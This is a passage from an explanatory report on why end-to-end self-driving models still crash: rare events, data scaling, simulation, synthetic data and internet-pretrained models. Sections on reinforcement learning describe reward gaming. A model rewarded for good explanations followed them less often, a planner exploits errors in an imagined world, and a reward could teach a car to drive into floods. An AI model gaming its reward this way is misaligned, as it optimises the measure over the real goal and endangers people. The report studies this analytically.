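They therefore held the total at 2 million demonstrations and changed the mix. They picked two kinds of side-road scene that the model handled poorly. Increasing the examples of the first kind from 4,972 to 7,218 cut the error by 9.7%, and increasing them to 21,836 cut it by 32.9%. For the second kind, going from 643 examples to 1,485 cut the error by 16.9%, and going to 2,569 cut it by 22.8%.

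Under the general law, with its exponent of 0.188, four times as much data of every kind should reduce the average error by about 23%. Four times as many examples of one kind of scene reduced the error in that scene by almost exactly as much, with about 1,900 more demonstrations instead of the 6 million needed to quadruple all the data. The comparison is rough, because the general law describes an average over many scenes, but it suggests that the error in a scene depends mainly on how many examples of that scene the model was trained on.

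If so, collecting random miles is a very slow way to fix a rare fault. If an event happens once in ten million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 6.4 billion miles to record it 643 times, the number of examples that Zheng and colleagues started with for their rarer scene. At four million miles a week, this would take about 30 years. Developers can search their logs for such events or create them artificially, but they must first know what to look for. Waymo learned that its cars were passing stopped school buses after they had already done so on public roads.

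Training on chosen scenes doesn't always help, either. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which generates training scenes from ordinary videos, found that the gains depended on how well the scenes matched the target cases, not on quantity alone. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), extra open-loop training on targeted scenes raised the AutoVLA model's rate of collisions with pedestrians from 36% to 75% when it had to drive through such scenes itself. Two rounds of closed-loop training improved all three models in the study.

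Zheng and colleagues also found some evidence that a model doesn't need examples of every situation. They removed two of their 23 kinds of scene from the training data, steering round an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse in these scenes than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations the difference was much smaller, and on the highway the model did better than in the similar scenes. It had apparently combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering round obstacles at low speed.

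This is the best reason to expect more data to help with situations nobody recorded. But Zheng and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's paths with recorded ones, and both removed scenes combine ordinary driving skills. It's less clear which familiar skills would have let the Cruise car detect that a person was underneath it.

### What do the models learn about other cars?

A driving model's error can fall because the model has learned to anticipate danger or only because it has become smoother at routine driving. To distinguish between these, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of models trained on increasing numbers of recorded scenes, up to about 80,000. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from this activity where another vehicle would be one to four seconds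 later. If the probe predicts better from the internal activity than from the raw inputs, the model has learned something about where that vehicle is going.

For the imitation model, driving performance levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, and the probe's advantage after about 10,000. More data helped the model ignore distant vehicles that didn't matter, but it still paid attention to nearby vehicles whether they were approaching or moving away.

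In runs that ended in a collision, the probe picked out the other vehicle clearly only in the last second (ten steps). A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres in that time. A model trained by reinforcement learning collided much less often, but in its few collisions it detected the other vehicle just as late. These results cover only crashes, so they leave out every case in which a model detected the danger in time. They help explain the remaining crashes but don't show how often the models detect danger too late.

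Jeon and colleagues also edited the models' internal activity to change where a model predicted another vehicle would go. Across three kinds of model, the planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, and correcting a wrong prediction often produced a more sensible plan. This resembles the test of replaying a crash with a correct description of the scene, and it suggests that bad plans come mainly from wrong estimates. However, the researchers used another probe to read the new plans and did not test the edited models' driving.

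Another of their tests removed the other vehicles. The cars left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. They had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic to tell where the road goes. The effect weakened with more data.

### The same route with something unusual on it

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much an unusual situation worsens a model's driving, using 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA simulator. Each pair has the same road and traffic, but one route contains an ordinary CARLA scenario and the other a changed version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road blocked by hay bales. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the changed routes. The table gives the share of routes that each model completed successfully.

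| Model | Ordinary routes | Unusual routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Rule-based planner | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On the unusual routes, the seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0, the best of the seven on ordinary routes, had the largest drop: it failed 15% of the ordinary routes and 42% of the unusual ones. Models that did well on ordinary routes still tended to do better on unusual ones, so skill on ordinary routes carries over to some extent.

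The rule-based planner's score hardly dropped on the unusual routes, which shows that those routes are drivable. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the planner's rules to cover the new scenarios, and it received the simulator's exact record of the scene, so the result doesn't show that rules generalise better than learning.

PlanT 2.0 also received exact positions. On roads that were completely blocked, its combined score fell by 69.5%, and better perception would not have helped because the model already had a correct description of the scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that it had been fitted too closely to the sizes and positions of the objects in its training data. In construction zones, it relied on the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign in the road, its score fell from 100 to 0.

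TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, had the opposite weakness and scored 0 when the sign was missing. On one blocked road, it detected the vehicle in front but still planned to drive at full speed. The four strongest learned models all failed completely when a wall stood across the road, usually one printed with a photograph of a road. Few drivers will ever meet such a wall, but the lidar could detect a solid object there.

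The models did much better when the unusual object required only familiar braking. In scenes with an animal, an altered stop sign or a strange vehicle ahead, their combined scores fell by about 7% on average. The scores fell by 54% in scenes that required a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting behind a full blockage or following people on foot. SimLingo, a model that can also describe the scene in words, collided in 87% of the tests with pedestrians walking along the road. It often described a car or a cyclist that wasn't there.

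Newer models do somewhat better. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists BevAD as completing 83.3% of the ordinary routes and 68.7% of the unusual ones, a relative drop of about 18%. BevAD completed more of the unusual routes than any of the seven earlier models. *AutoAgent0* then adds checks that run while the car drives, and these improve the results without retraining.

The roads are simulated, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim their numbers carry over to real ones. The benchmark also compares finished models without varying how much training data each one had. Training on more kinds of blockage might well close part of the gap.

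### Will the gains continue?

Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) make one of the most optimistic cases in *DriveVLA-W0*. They argue that large models stop improving because imitation gives them too little to learn from, since each scene comes with only a few numbers describing the driver's path. They also trained their model to predict future camera images, so it had a whole picture to learn from at each step. They report that this extra task helped more as the training data grew, up to 70 million frames. A plateau in one study may therefore disappear with a different training method, much as Naumann and colleagues' larger network learned more from the same hours of driving.

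Recording the movements of other road users may also be a cheaper way to collect useful data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on these movements and found that ten observed miles helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, however, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

But Li and colleagues tested on just 100 challenging scenarios. A model that crashes in 1% of such scenarios has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a crash. So a test of this size can show that a model is improving at hard driving without ruling out a rare kind of crash.

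Average error can also fall without any improvement in rare, dangerous scenes. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerous and strange, and the model's error there is 20 times as large as elsewhere. These scenes contribute about 0.2% of the average. If the error halves in ordinary scenes and doesn't change in the strange ones, the average still falls by 49.9%. A scaling curve would look the same if the error had halved in every scene.

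A planner can have a lower average error than another and still drive less safely. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked 151 hard scenes from a Waymo dataset to see whether each planner's path added a danger that the human expert's path did not have. Of three planners, Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path, at 2.44 metres on average, but added a danger in 65% of the scenes. RAP was the furthest away, at 2.62 metres, and added one in 51%. Even among the paths that scored best on an existing scale based on human ratings, 40% added a danger.

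These percentages make the planners look more dangerous than they are, because Sun and colleagues told their annotators to be cautious and many of the dangers counted were poor driving habits. Dangers in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's. The three planners' average errors were also so close that their order means little. The more useful finding is that a path that swings into a gap can be as far from the expert's path as one that swings towards a pedestrian.

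More road data will very probably keep improving these models, especially if developers enlarge the models and choose scenes carefully. A fairly simple experiment could test whether it also closes the gap between ordinary and unusual scenes. Researchers could train one model on increasingly large amounts of data and run each version on matched routes like those in Fail2Drive. Jeon and colleagues' test with the empty roads comes closest to this. In that test, more data reduced the harm from the change, but the largest training set did not remove it.

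## Can simulation, synthetic data or internet training supply the rare cases?

Even a large fleet could take decades to record enough examples of a very rare event, so developers look for them elsewhere. They can deliberately make simulated traffic dangerous, or generate camera and lidar data for scenes their cars never recorded. They can also start from a model that has already learned about floods and police officers from the internet. These methods help, but nearly all the published evidence for them comes from simulators.

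### Simulated traffic that seeks out crashes

Almost all the driving in a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic is uneventful. Importance sampling, a statistical method, makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the results for the change.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes violently in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the self-driving car crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. The car then crashes once per 100,000 encounters on average, so engineers would have to simulate about that many ordinary encounters to see one crash. If they make the simulated driver brake violently in half of all encounters, they would see about 50 crashes in 1,000 encounters.

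Each of these crashes counts for less than a full crash. Its weight is the natural probability of violent braking divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The 50 crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 encounters gives one in 100,000 again. In general, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that run in natural traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered simulation.

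The method becomes harder to use when many vehicles interact, because the weights multiply. A crash that follows one manoeuvre the simulator made ten times as likely has a weight of about a tenth, but a crash that follows ten such manoeuvres has a weight of about one ten-billionth. A few crashes with large weights then dominate the estimate, which can change a lot from one set of runs to the next. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that many testing methods therefore handle only short stretches of driving with few road users.

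*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that keeps most of the traffic natural and changes only a few manoeuvres. The difficulty is choosing which vehicle should do what, and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network trained to make that choice.

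Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because nearly every moment of simulated traffic is harmless and gives the network no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning discards the harmless moments and joins the dangerous ones together, so the network learns only from moments that could have affected the outcome. In a preliminary test, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and earned 20 points whenever that car crashed. Discarding 99.3% of the time steps let the network learn to cause crashes, whereas the same algorithm made no progress when it trained on every step.

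The main test used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The self-driving car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 310 in the altered traffic. To estimate the natural crash rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 drives in altered traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, which is about 2,100 times as many. The reduction in drives was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes in altered traffic had unequal weights, so the estimate required about 290 crashes instead of 30. On a model of a busy German roundabout, the number of drives needed fell by a factor of about 2,400.

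Producing more crashes did not always give a better estimate. One training method raised the simulated crash rate further, but the estimate based on the resulting traffic was lower than the car's true crash rate. The method may have kept repeating the crashes that were easiest to cause and missed other kinds.

The correction also depends on knowing how people drive. In the example above, if real drivers brake violently once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulations won't fix that. Feng and colleagues modelled natural traffic from recorded driving. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* reports that they mainly varied moving objects and road layout, and mentions weather as a possible extension.

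If the traffic model gives an event zero probability, the event won't appear in the altered traffic either. A model built from ordinary lane changes and braking would never generate a crash like the one in San Francisco, where the Nissan threw a pedestrian into the car's path. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, choose test cases from a very large study of natural driving so that they are representative but also cover high-risk situations. These test cases are also limited to situations that somebody recorded.

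These methods measure how often a car crashes. Feng and colleagues left training cars on the dangerous encounters for later work. The University of Michigan (2026), where much of this research took place, has since announced that training on crash data and on simulated and real near misses can improve safety by "up to 90%". This is the most favourable figure, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

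### Scenes that no car recorded

Traffic simulators of this kind move vehicles around a map, but a car's perception software needs images and lidar readings. A generative world model can produce both. It is a neural network, usually trained on large amounts of video, that generates the next moments of a scene from the previous ones and from instructions.

Many of these models work by removing noise. In training, the software mixes a real clip $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

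$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture $z_\sigma$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - z$, the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To create a new clip, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. A text prompt, a road layout or the car's own steering can guide each step. If steering is one of the inputs, the scene changes with what the car does, so engineers can use the model for closed-loop driving.

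Waymo published its world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so Waymo trained the model further to generate readings that match the images. Engineers can generate a scene by describing it in words, place other road users in it, or change what the Waymo car did in a recorded drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

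This is an advance on replaying logs, because Genie's videos show many things that no Waymo car has encountered. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how much the generated scenes improve its driving. Some of the scenes would also be hard to check. Waymo can compare a generated street with a recorded one, but it probably has no lidar recording of a tornado.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists hallucination and drift among the common faults of world models. Drift occurs because the model generates each moment from earlier moments it generated, so small errors accumulate. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, and has built a more efficient version of its world model for them. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving.

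Some planners practise inside a world model without generating images. Zeng and Dong describe Think2Drive, which learns a compressed numerical description of how traffic changes and runs many imagined drives in parallel. They credit it with expert-level driving after efficient training. But a planner can learn to exploit errors in the imagined traffic. For example, if imagined drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in will seem safe.

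Engineers must also think of a scene before they can request it. Cruise's engineers could have simulated the San Francisco crash in advance only if somebody had thought of it. Randomly varying the scenes would uncover some surprises, but only within what the engineers chose to vary.

Thinking of the hazard may not be enough, either. Waymo published a simulation of a cul-de-sac under flood water with furniture floating in it. About two months later, a Waymo car detected real flood water and drove into it, as described earlier. Waymo hasn't said whether it had trained its cars on simulated floods, so the incident doesn't show that such training failed, only that the company had thought of the hazard beforehand.

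### Adding the missing camera views

*OpenLongTail*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Texas A&M University, NVIDIA and other institutions, generates less of each scene and starts from video of real unusual events. Many such videos come from a single dashcam, but driving models usually need views from several cameras pointing in different directions.

The software first estimates the car's path from the front video and smooths that path. It then estimates how far away each object in the video is and works out where it would appear in the side cameras' images. For the rear cameras, it uses earlier front images, because the car has since driven past what they show. A generative model fills in the rest, using the views it has already produced to keep neighbouring cameras' views consistent.

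The researchers trained Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model, on such clips and tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and produces new camera images as the car moves through them. The table shows a driving score (higher is better), followed by the share of runs with a collision.

| Added training | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
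|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457, 71.4% | 0.534, 50% | 0.575, 50% | 0.683, 50% | 0.534, 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary drives | 0.659, 25% | 0.670, 0% | 0.733, 0% | 0.936, 0% | 0.716, 11.1% |
| Ordinary drives and NVIDIA clips with generated views | 0.747, 0% | 0.662, 0% | 0.717, 0% | 0.935, 0% | 0.748, 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo clips with generated views | 0.699, 12.5% | 0.689, 0% | 0.765, 0% | 0.950, 0% | 0.748, 5.6% |

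Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary drives picked at random. This cut the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1%, perhaps because it adapted the model to the cameras used in the test. Adding the NVIDIA clips of rare events then helped only at complex intersections, and scores in the other three categories fell slightly.

Adding clips from a public Waymo dataset had the opposite effect. The score rose for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but fell at complex intersections, where a collision reappeared. The content of the clips probably explains the difference. The NVIDIA clips included 62 cases of police officers or workers directing traffic, while the Waymo clips had none. Lane markings were weak or overridden by cones or closures in 671 NVIDIA clips, compared with 52 from Waymo. The software can add a side view to a clip of a police officer, but it needs existing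 footage of the officer to do so.

These differences come from very few runs. The researchers describe tests on 53 events, but the averages and percentages for the trained models are consistent with only 18 runs in total. An 11.1% collision rate would then mean two collisions. A model that collided in 10% of such runs would have a 15% chance of completing 18 without a collision, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of safety.

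The test better supports a narrower claim, that generated views can stand in for real ones. When the researchers trained the model on the NVIDIA clips with the original side cameras, it scored 0.764 on average, slightly more than the 0.748 with generated views. It had no collisions in either case. The generated video has some visible faults from one frame to the next, and the rear views are less accurate than the side views. The test didn't show whether the less accurate rear views matter, because Alpamayo-R1 used only the front and side cameras.

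### What a model can learn from the internet

A vision-language model trained on internet text and images may recognise a flooded road or an officer's raised hand without having seen either in driving data. Developers can build a driving model on top of one, hoping the result will use this general knowledge in unfamiliar situations. Waymo's system, for example, includes a vision-language model for unusual scenes.

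*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives detailed results for a model of this kind. NVIDIA started from its own vision-language model and used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities, so the model relied on far more than internet knowledge. NVIDIA then trained it on 700,000 clips with short written explanations of what the car did and why. When it drives, the model writes an explanation like these before it plans a path.

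Other software generated many of these explanations, and a wrong one could teach the driving system a false cause, much like the dashboard light described earlier. NVIDIA therefore instructed the labeling software to look for causes only in the two seconds before the decision, so that it wouldn't explain a driver's action by something that happened later.

The explanations helped the model predict what human drivers did. On a set of hard scenes, its average distance from the human's path over six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. However, this measure counts only the best of six proposed paths, and a car would have to choose one without knowing which was best.

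NVIDIA also tested the model in AlpaSim, in 75 difficult scenarios lasting 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version trained without explanations. NVIDIA reports 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but the drop was from 4% to 3%, with margins of three and two percentage points. When NVIDIA left out close encounters from behind, the two versions averaged almost the same distance between incidents, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. These results suggest that training with explanations helps the car stay on the road, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents collisions.

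The simulator also limits what the test can show. Other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, whereas a real pedestrian might step back from a car that fails to slow down, or hesitate if it stops unexpectedly. The rebuilt images also become unreliable when the car moves far from the recorded route, so NVIDIA excluded incidents in which the car had strayed by more than four metres. The test might therefore not count a crash in which the car swerved widely around an obstacle and hit something else.

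Both versions in this comparison started from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them shows what the written explanations added but doesn't measure the value of internet training. To measure that, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with internet pretraining and one without, and test both on hazards removed from the driving data.

The results in *OpenLongTail* are less encouraging. Before the extra training, Alpamayo-R1 collided in 58.8% of its runs, and a newer version, Alpamayo 1.5, collided in 61.1%. In NVIDIA's own tests in the same simulator, Alpamayo-R1 had a close encounter in only 3% of scenarios. The two tests used different scenes, and probably different camera set-ups and model versions, so they don't contradict each other. But the gap is a good reason not to use either figure to estimate how the model would drive on real streets. NVIDIA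 also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car in city traffic and reports that it drove successfully and planned fast enough, in 99 milliseconds, but the published results don't include a crash rate for those drives.

A model can also describe the right action but plan a different one. At one stop sign, an early version correctly wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but the path it planned stopped halfway and never continued. Before reinforcement learning, the model's explanation matched its planned path only 62% of the time, according to an automatic check that also counted unclear explanations as failures. A model could describe a police officer's signal correctly and still plan to drive past.

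### Practice still depends on the reward

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the explanations and the driving consistent with each other. It tried several combinations of rewards, so we can see what each one changed. A separate AI model gave the explanation scores in this table, on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Rewards | Distance from human path | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
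|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good explanations, matching path | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Good explanations, matching path, safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's reinforcement learning mostly improved what the company had chosen to reward. When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the model wrote better ones but followed them less often. Rewarding a match between explanation and path fixed this and brought the driving closer to the human's, but close encounters remained almost as common as before any reinforcement learning. They fell clearly only when NVIDIA also penalised unsafe paths.

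*Bibliometric and Visualization Analysis of Path Planning and Trajectory Tracking Research* warns that skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the road. Generating more scenes also can't correct a bad reward. Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing its route and loses 1,000 for a collision. On an empty flooded road the car has nothing to hit, so driving through the water earns 100 points and turning back earns fewer. After practising on 10,000 simulated floods, the car would be more likely to drive into a real one. To learn to stop, it would need a simulator that models what deep water does to a car and a reward that penalises driving into it.

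## Why might some crashes remain however much data is collected?

Recorded, simulated and internet data can all improve a driving model, but there are four reasons to expect some crashes to remain. A car may meet a kind of situation that its data didn't contain. Each repair may remove only a tiny share of the risk. Roads keep changing after developers record them. And a moving car needs distance to stop, even if its software understands every scene perfectly.

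### How likely is a situation nobody has recorded?

Statisticians can estimate the probability of meeting something absent from all their data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

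Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 unusual situations. Most belong to kinds that come up repeatedly, such as debris in the lane or a dog on the road, but 40 are the only ones of their kind in the log. The estimate is then that about 4% (40/1,000) of future unusual situations should be of a kind the fleet has never logged. This works because each of those 40 would have been new to the fleet if it had come last, while each of the other 960 would have matched a kind already logged.

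Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the unseen probability accurately for every possible mix of kinds. They constructed pairs of mixes that can produce exactly the same observations although their unseen probabilities differ by 40%. Good-Turing does work for heavy-tailed mixes, the ones that worry safety engineers most, in which very rare kinds together make up a substantial share.

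More data lowers the unseen probability, but often slowly. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculated the rate for a deliberately simple learner, which handles every kind it has seen before and fails on all others. Suppose the $k$-th commonest kind has a frequency $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-a}$, where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. After $n$ observations, the unseen probability is

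$$u_n = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n \approx c\,n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

Here $(1-p_k)^n$ is the chance that kind $k$ has not appeared yet, $p_k$ is the chance that it comes next, and $c$ is a constant that depends on $a$. Halving the unseen probability takes four times the data if $a$ is 2 and eight times if $a$ is 1.5. The table shows this approximation for both values.

| Situations observed | Unseen probability, $a = 1.5$ | Unseen probability, $a = 2$ |
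|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 2.2% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 0.069% |
| 1 billion | 0.094% | 0.0022% |

The probability keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The right value of $a$ for city streets is unknown, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The decline would be much faster if the number of kinds were limited. With 10,000 equally common kinds, the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind would be 37% after 10,000 observations but less than 0.005% after 100,000.

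### What counts as a new kind?

These calculations depend on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise had surely recorded pedestrians in the road many times, but probably never one thrown over from the next lane. The crash therefore counts as a new kind of situation only if the categories are narrow enough to separate the two. A company could get a reassuringly low estimate just by using broad categories.

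*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. It then calculated how many scenes a dataset would need to have a 95% chance of containing every known category, plus one new category that makes up a thousandth of all scenes. The dataset would need about 3,900 scenes for 64 categories but about 35,800 for 253, because many of the finer categories were very rare.

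Roßberg and colleagues estimated that finding a new category that makes up only one scene in 100,000 would take about 300,000 scenes, however many categories they used. Such a category is so rare that most of the time is spent waiting for it to appear. These numbers are approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenes, similarly found no objective way to separate known situations from unknown ones.

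Good-Turing also assumes that observations are independent, which fails when a whole fleet meets the same surprise at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman gives the example of a power cut that turns off all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time. The power cut would also distort the estimate, because each of the 1,000 cars would log the same power cut and it would not count as a one-off.

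### Repairing one kind at a time

Fixing one kind of dangerous surprise removes little of the risk when the risk is spread across many rare kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases in which a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Fixing one kind removes 1% of the risk in the first case but only 0.001% in the second.

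Suppose a self-driving car meets a situation its engineers didn't anticipate once every million miles, on average. A billion miles of testing would then produce about 1,000 of these surprises. If there were 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the engineers would see each kind about ten times and could, with luck, repair them all. If there were 100,000 equally common kinds, they would see only about 1% of them. Even if every repair worked, the average distance between surprises would rise only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

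By the same arithmetic, halving the risk from 100,000 kinds would take about 69 billion miles. Waymo would need more than 300 years to drive that far at its early 2026 rate of four million miles a week. With 100 kinds, it would need about four months.

A company could use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which of these situations it is in. If the 1,000 surprises it logged over a billion miles came from 100 kinds, almost none would be the only one of its kind in the log. If they came from 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be.

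Real roads are probably somewhere in between, because some surprises are much more common than others. If their frequencies follow the power law above with $a = 1.5$, repairing the ten most common kinds removes 76% of the risk, and repairing the next ten removes only 7%. Early repairs would then look very successful even if the remaining risk was hard to reduce. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides, and it is still uncertain whether surprises follow such a distribution.

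There are good reasons to expect many kinds of new situations, though. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a situation may be new only because it combines familiar features in a new way. A stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian are all familiar. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is leaning on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Fifty such features can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 groups of four. Most of these combinations need no special response, but nobody can check them all in advance.

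Uber's self-driving software had a rule that it wait one second before emergency braking, and no amount of training data would have changed that rule. Koopman therefore goes too far when he writes that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, meaning something missing or under-represented in the training data. His definition would count every software fault as a shortage of data.

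His arithmetic is also optimistic in assuming that every repair works. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a repair meant to prevent this. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes failed repairs more likely, because it is hard to work out which new data will remove an unwanted behavior, but he presents this as speculation.

Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the more modest claim that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. The second claim seems better because it depends on how many kinds of unknown hazard there are and what it costs to find them, both of which can be measured in principle.

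### Rare events teach a model very little

A model can also fail to learn from a rare event that its data does contain. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Unlike Koopman, they argue that it doesn't matter much whether the distribution has a long tail, because a single kind of danger would cause the same difficulty if it were rare enough.

Training computes a small correction to a neural network's parameters from each example and averages the corrections over a batch. If one example in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one. The other examples mostly add random variation to the average.

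Liu and Feng prove a result for the case in which ordinary examples teach the model nothing about safety on average. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are dangerous, $V_{\text{all}}$ the variance of the average correction, and $V_{\text{dangerous}}$ its variance when the training counts only the corrections from dangerous examples. Then

$$V_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\,V_{\text{dangerous}}$$

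If $\rho$ is one in a million, using every example makes the variance at least a million times as large, so the typical random error is at least a thousand times as large. The proof also assumes that corrections from dangerous and ordinary examples are about the same size, which is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The usual methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, according to Liu and Feng, while driving data often exceeds a million to one. As a car gets safer, it also produces fewer failures to learn from.

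This is mainly an argument against collecting more ordinary driving. Developers can instead train on the dangerous moments alone, which is how dense reinforcement learning sped up the search for crashes in simulated traffic. The 2022 version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* adds that, besides crashes, the training data must also include near misses in which the car did the right thing, so that the model can learn which actions prevent a crash. But as with any targeted data, engineers must already know which dangers to look for.

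### The roads keep changing

So far we have assumed that a car will keep meeting the same mix of situations. But cities change their road layouts, manufacturers introduce new vehicles, and robotaxi companies move into places with different customs. Koopman lists some of these customs from Pittsburgh and elsewhere, including chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and students who run across a busy road from their bus just before classes start. Another is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green.

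People may also change their behaviour around robotaxis. A pedestrian who has learned that these cars always stop may step out in front of one more readily than in front of a human driver. Recordings of human driving would not show this, because the people in them were reacting to human drivers. This effect is plausible, but its size is unclear.

Old data can't prevent crashes in kinds of situations that appear only after it was recorded. Suppose 20 new dangerous kinds of situations appear each year, each occurs once per 10 million miles, and the company takes six months to find and repair each one. About ten kinds are then unrepaired at any time, and together they cause one dangerous encounter per million miles. Collecting ten more years of old recordings would not reduce this rate, but halving the repair time would halve it. Six months is plausible, since Waymo took almost that long to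 finish updating its cars after its hand-signal crash.

A larger fleet would encounter new dangers sooner. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would first encounter a situation that occurs once per 10 million miles after two and a half weeks on average. A situation that occurs once per billion miles would take nearly five years, and by then the roads may have changed again.

New things on the road often resemble old ones, so their appearance is a weaker reason for crashes to remain than it first seems. A new model of delivery van should cause little trouble for a car that already handles vans. A new custom that reverses who goes first is much harder to handle, because the car has to respond differently to a scene that looks familiar.

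### How far does a car need to stop?

Even perfect software can't stop a car instantly. If the car travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $b$, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

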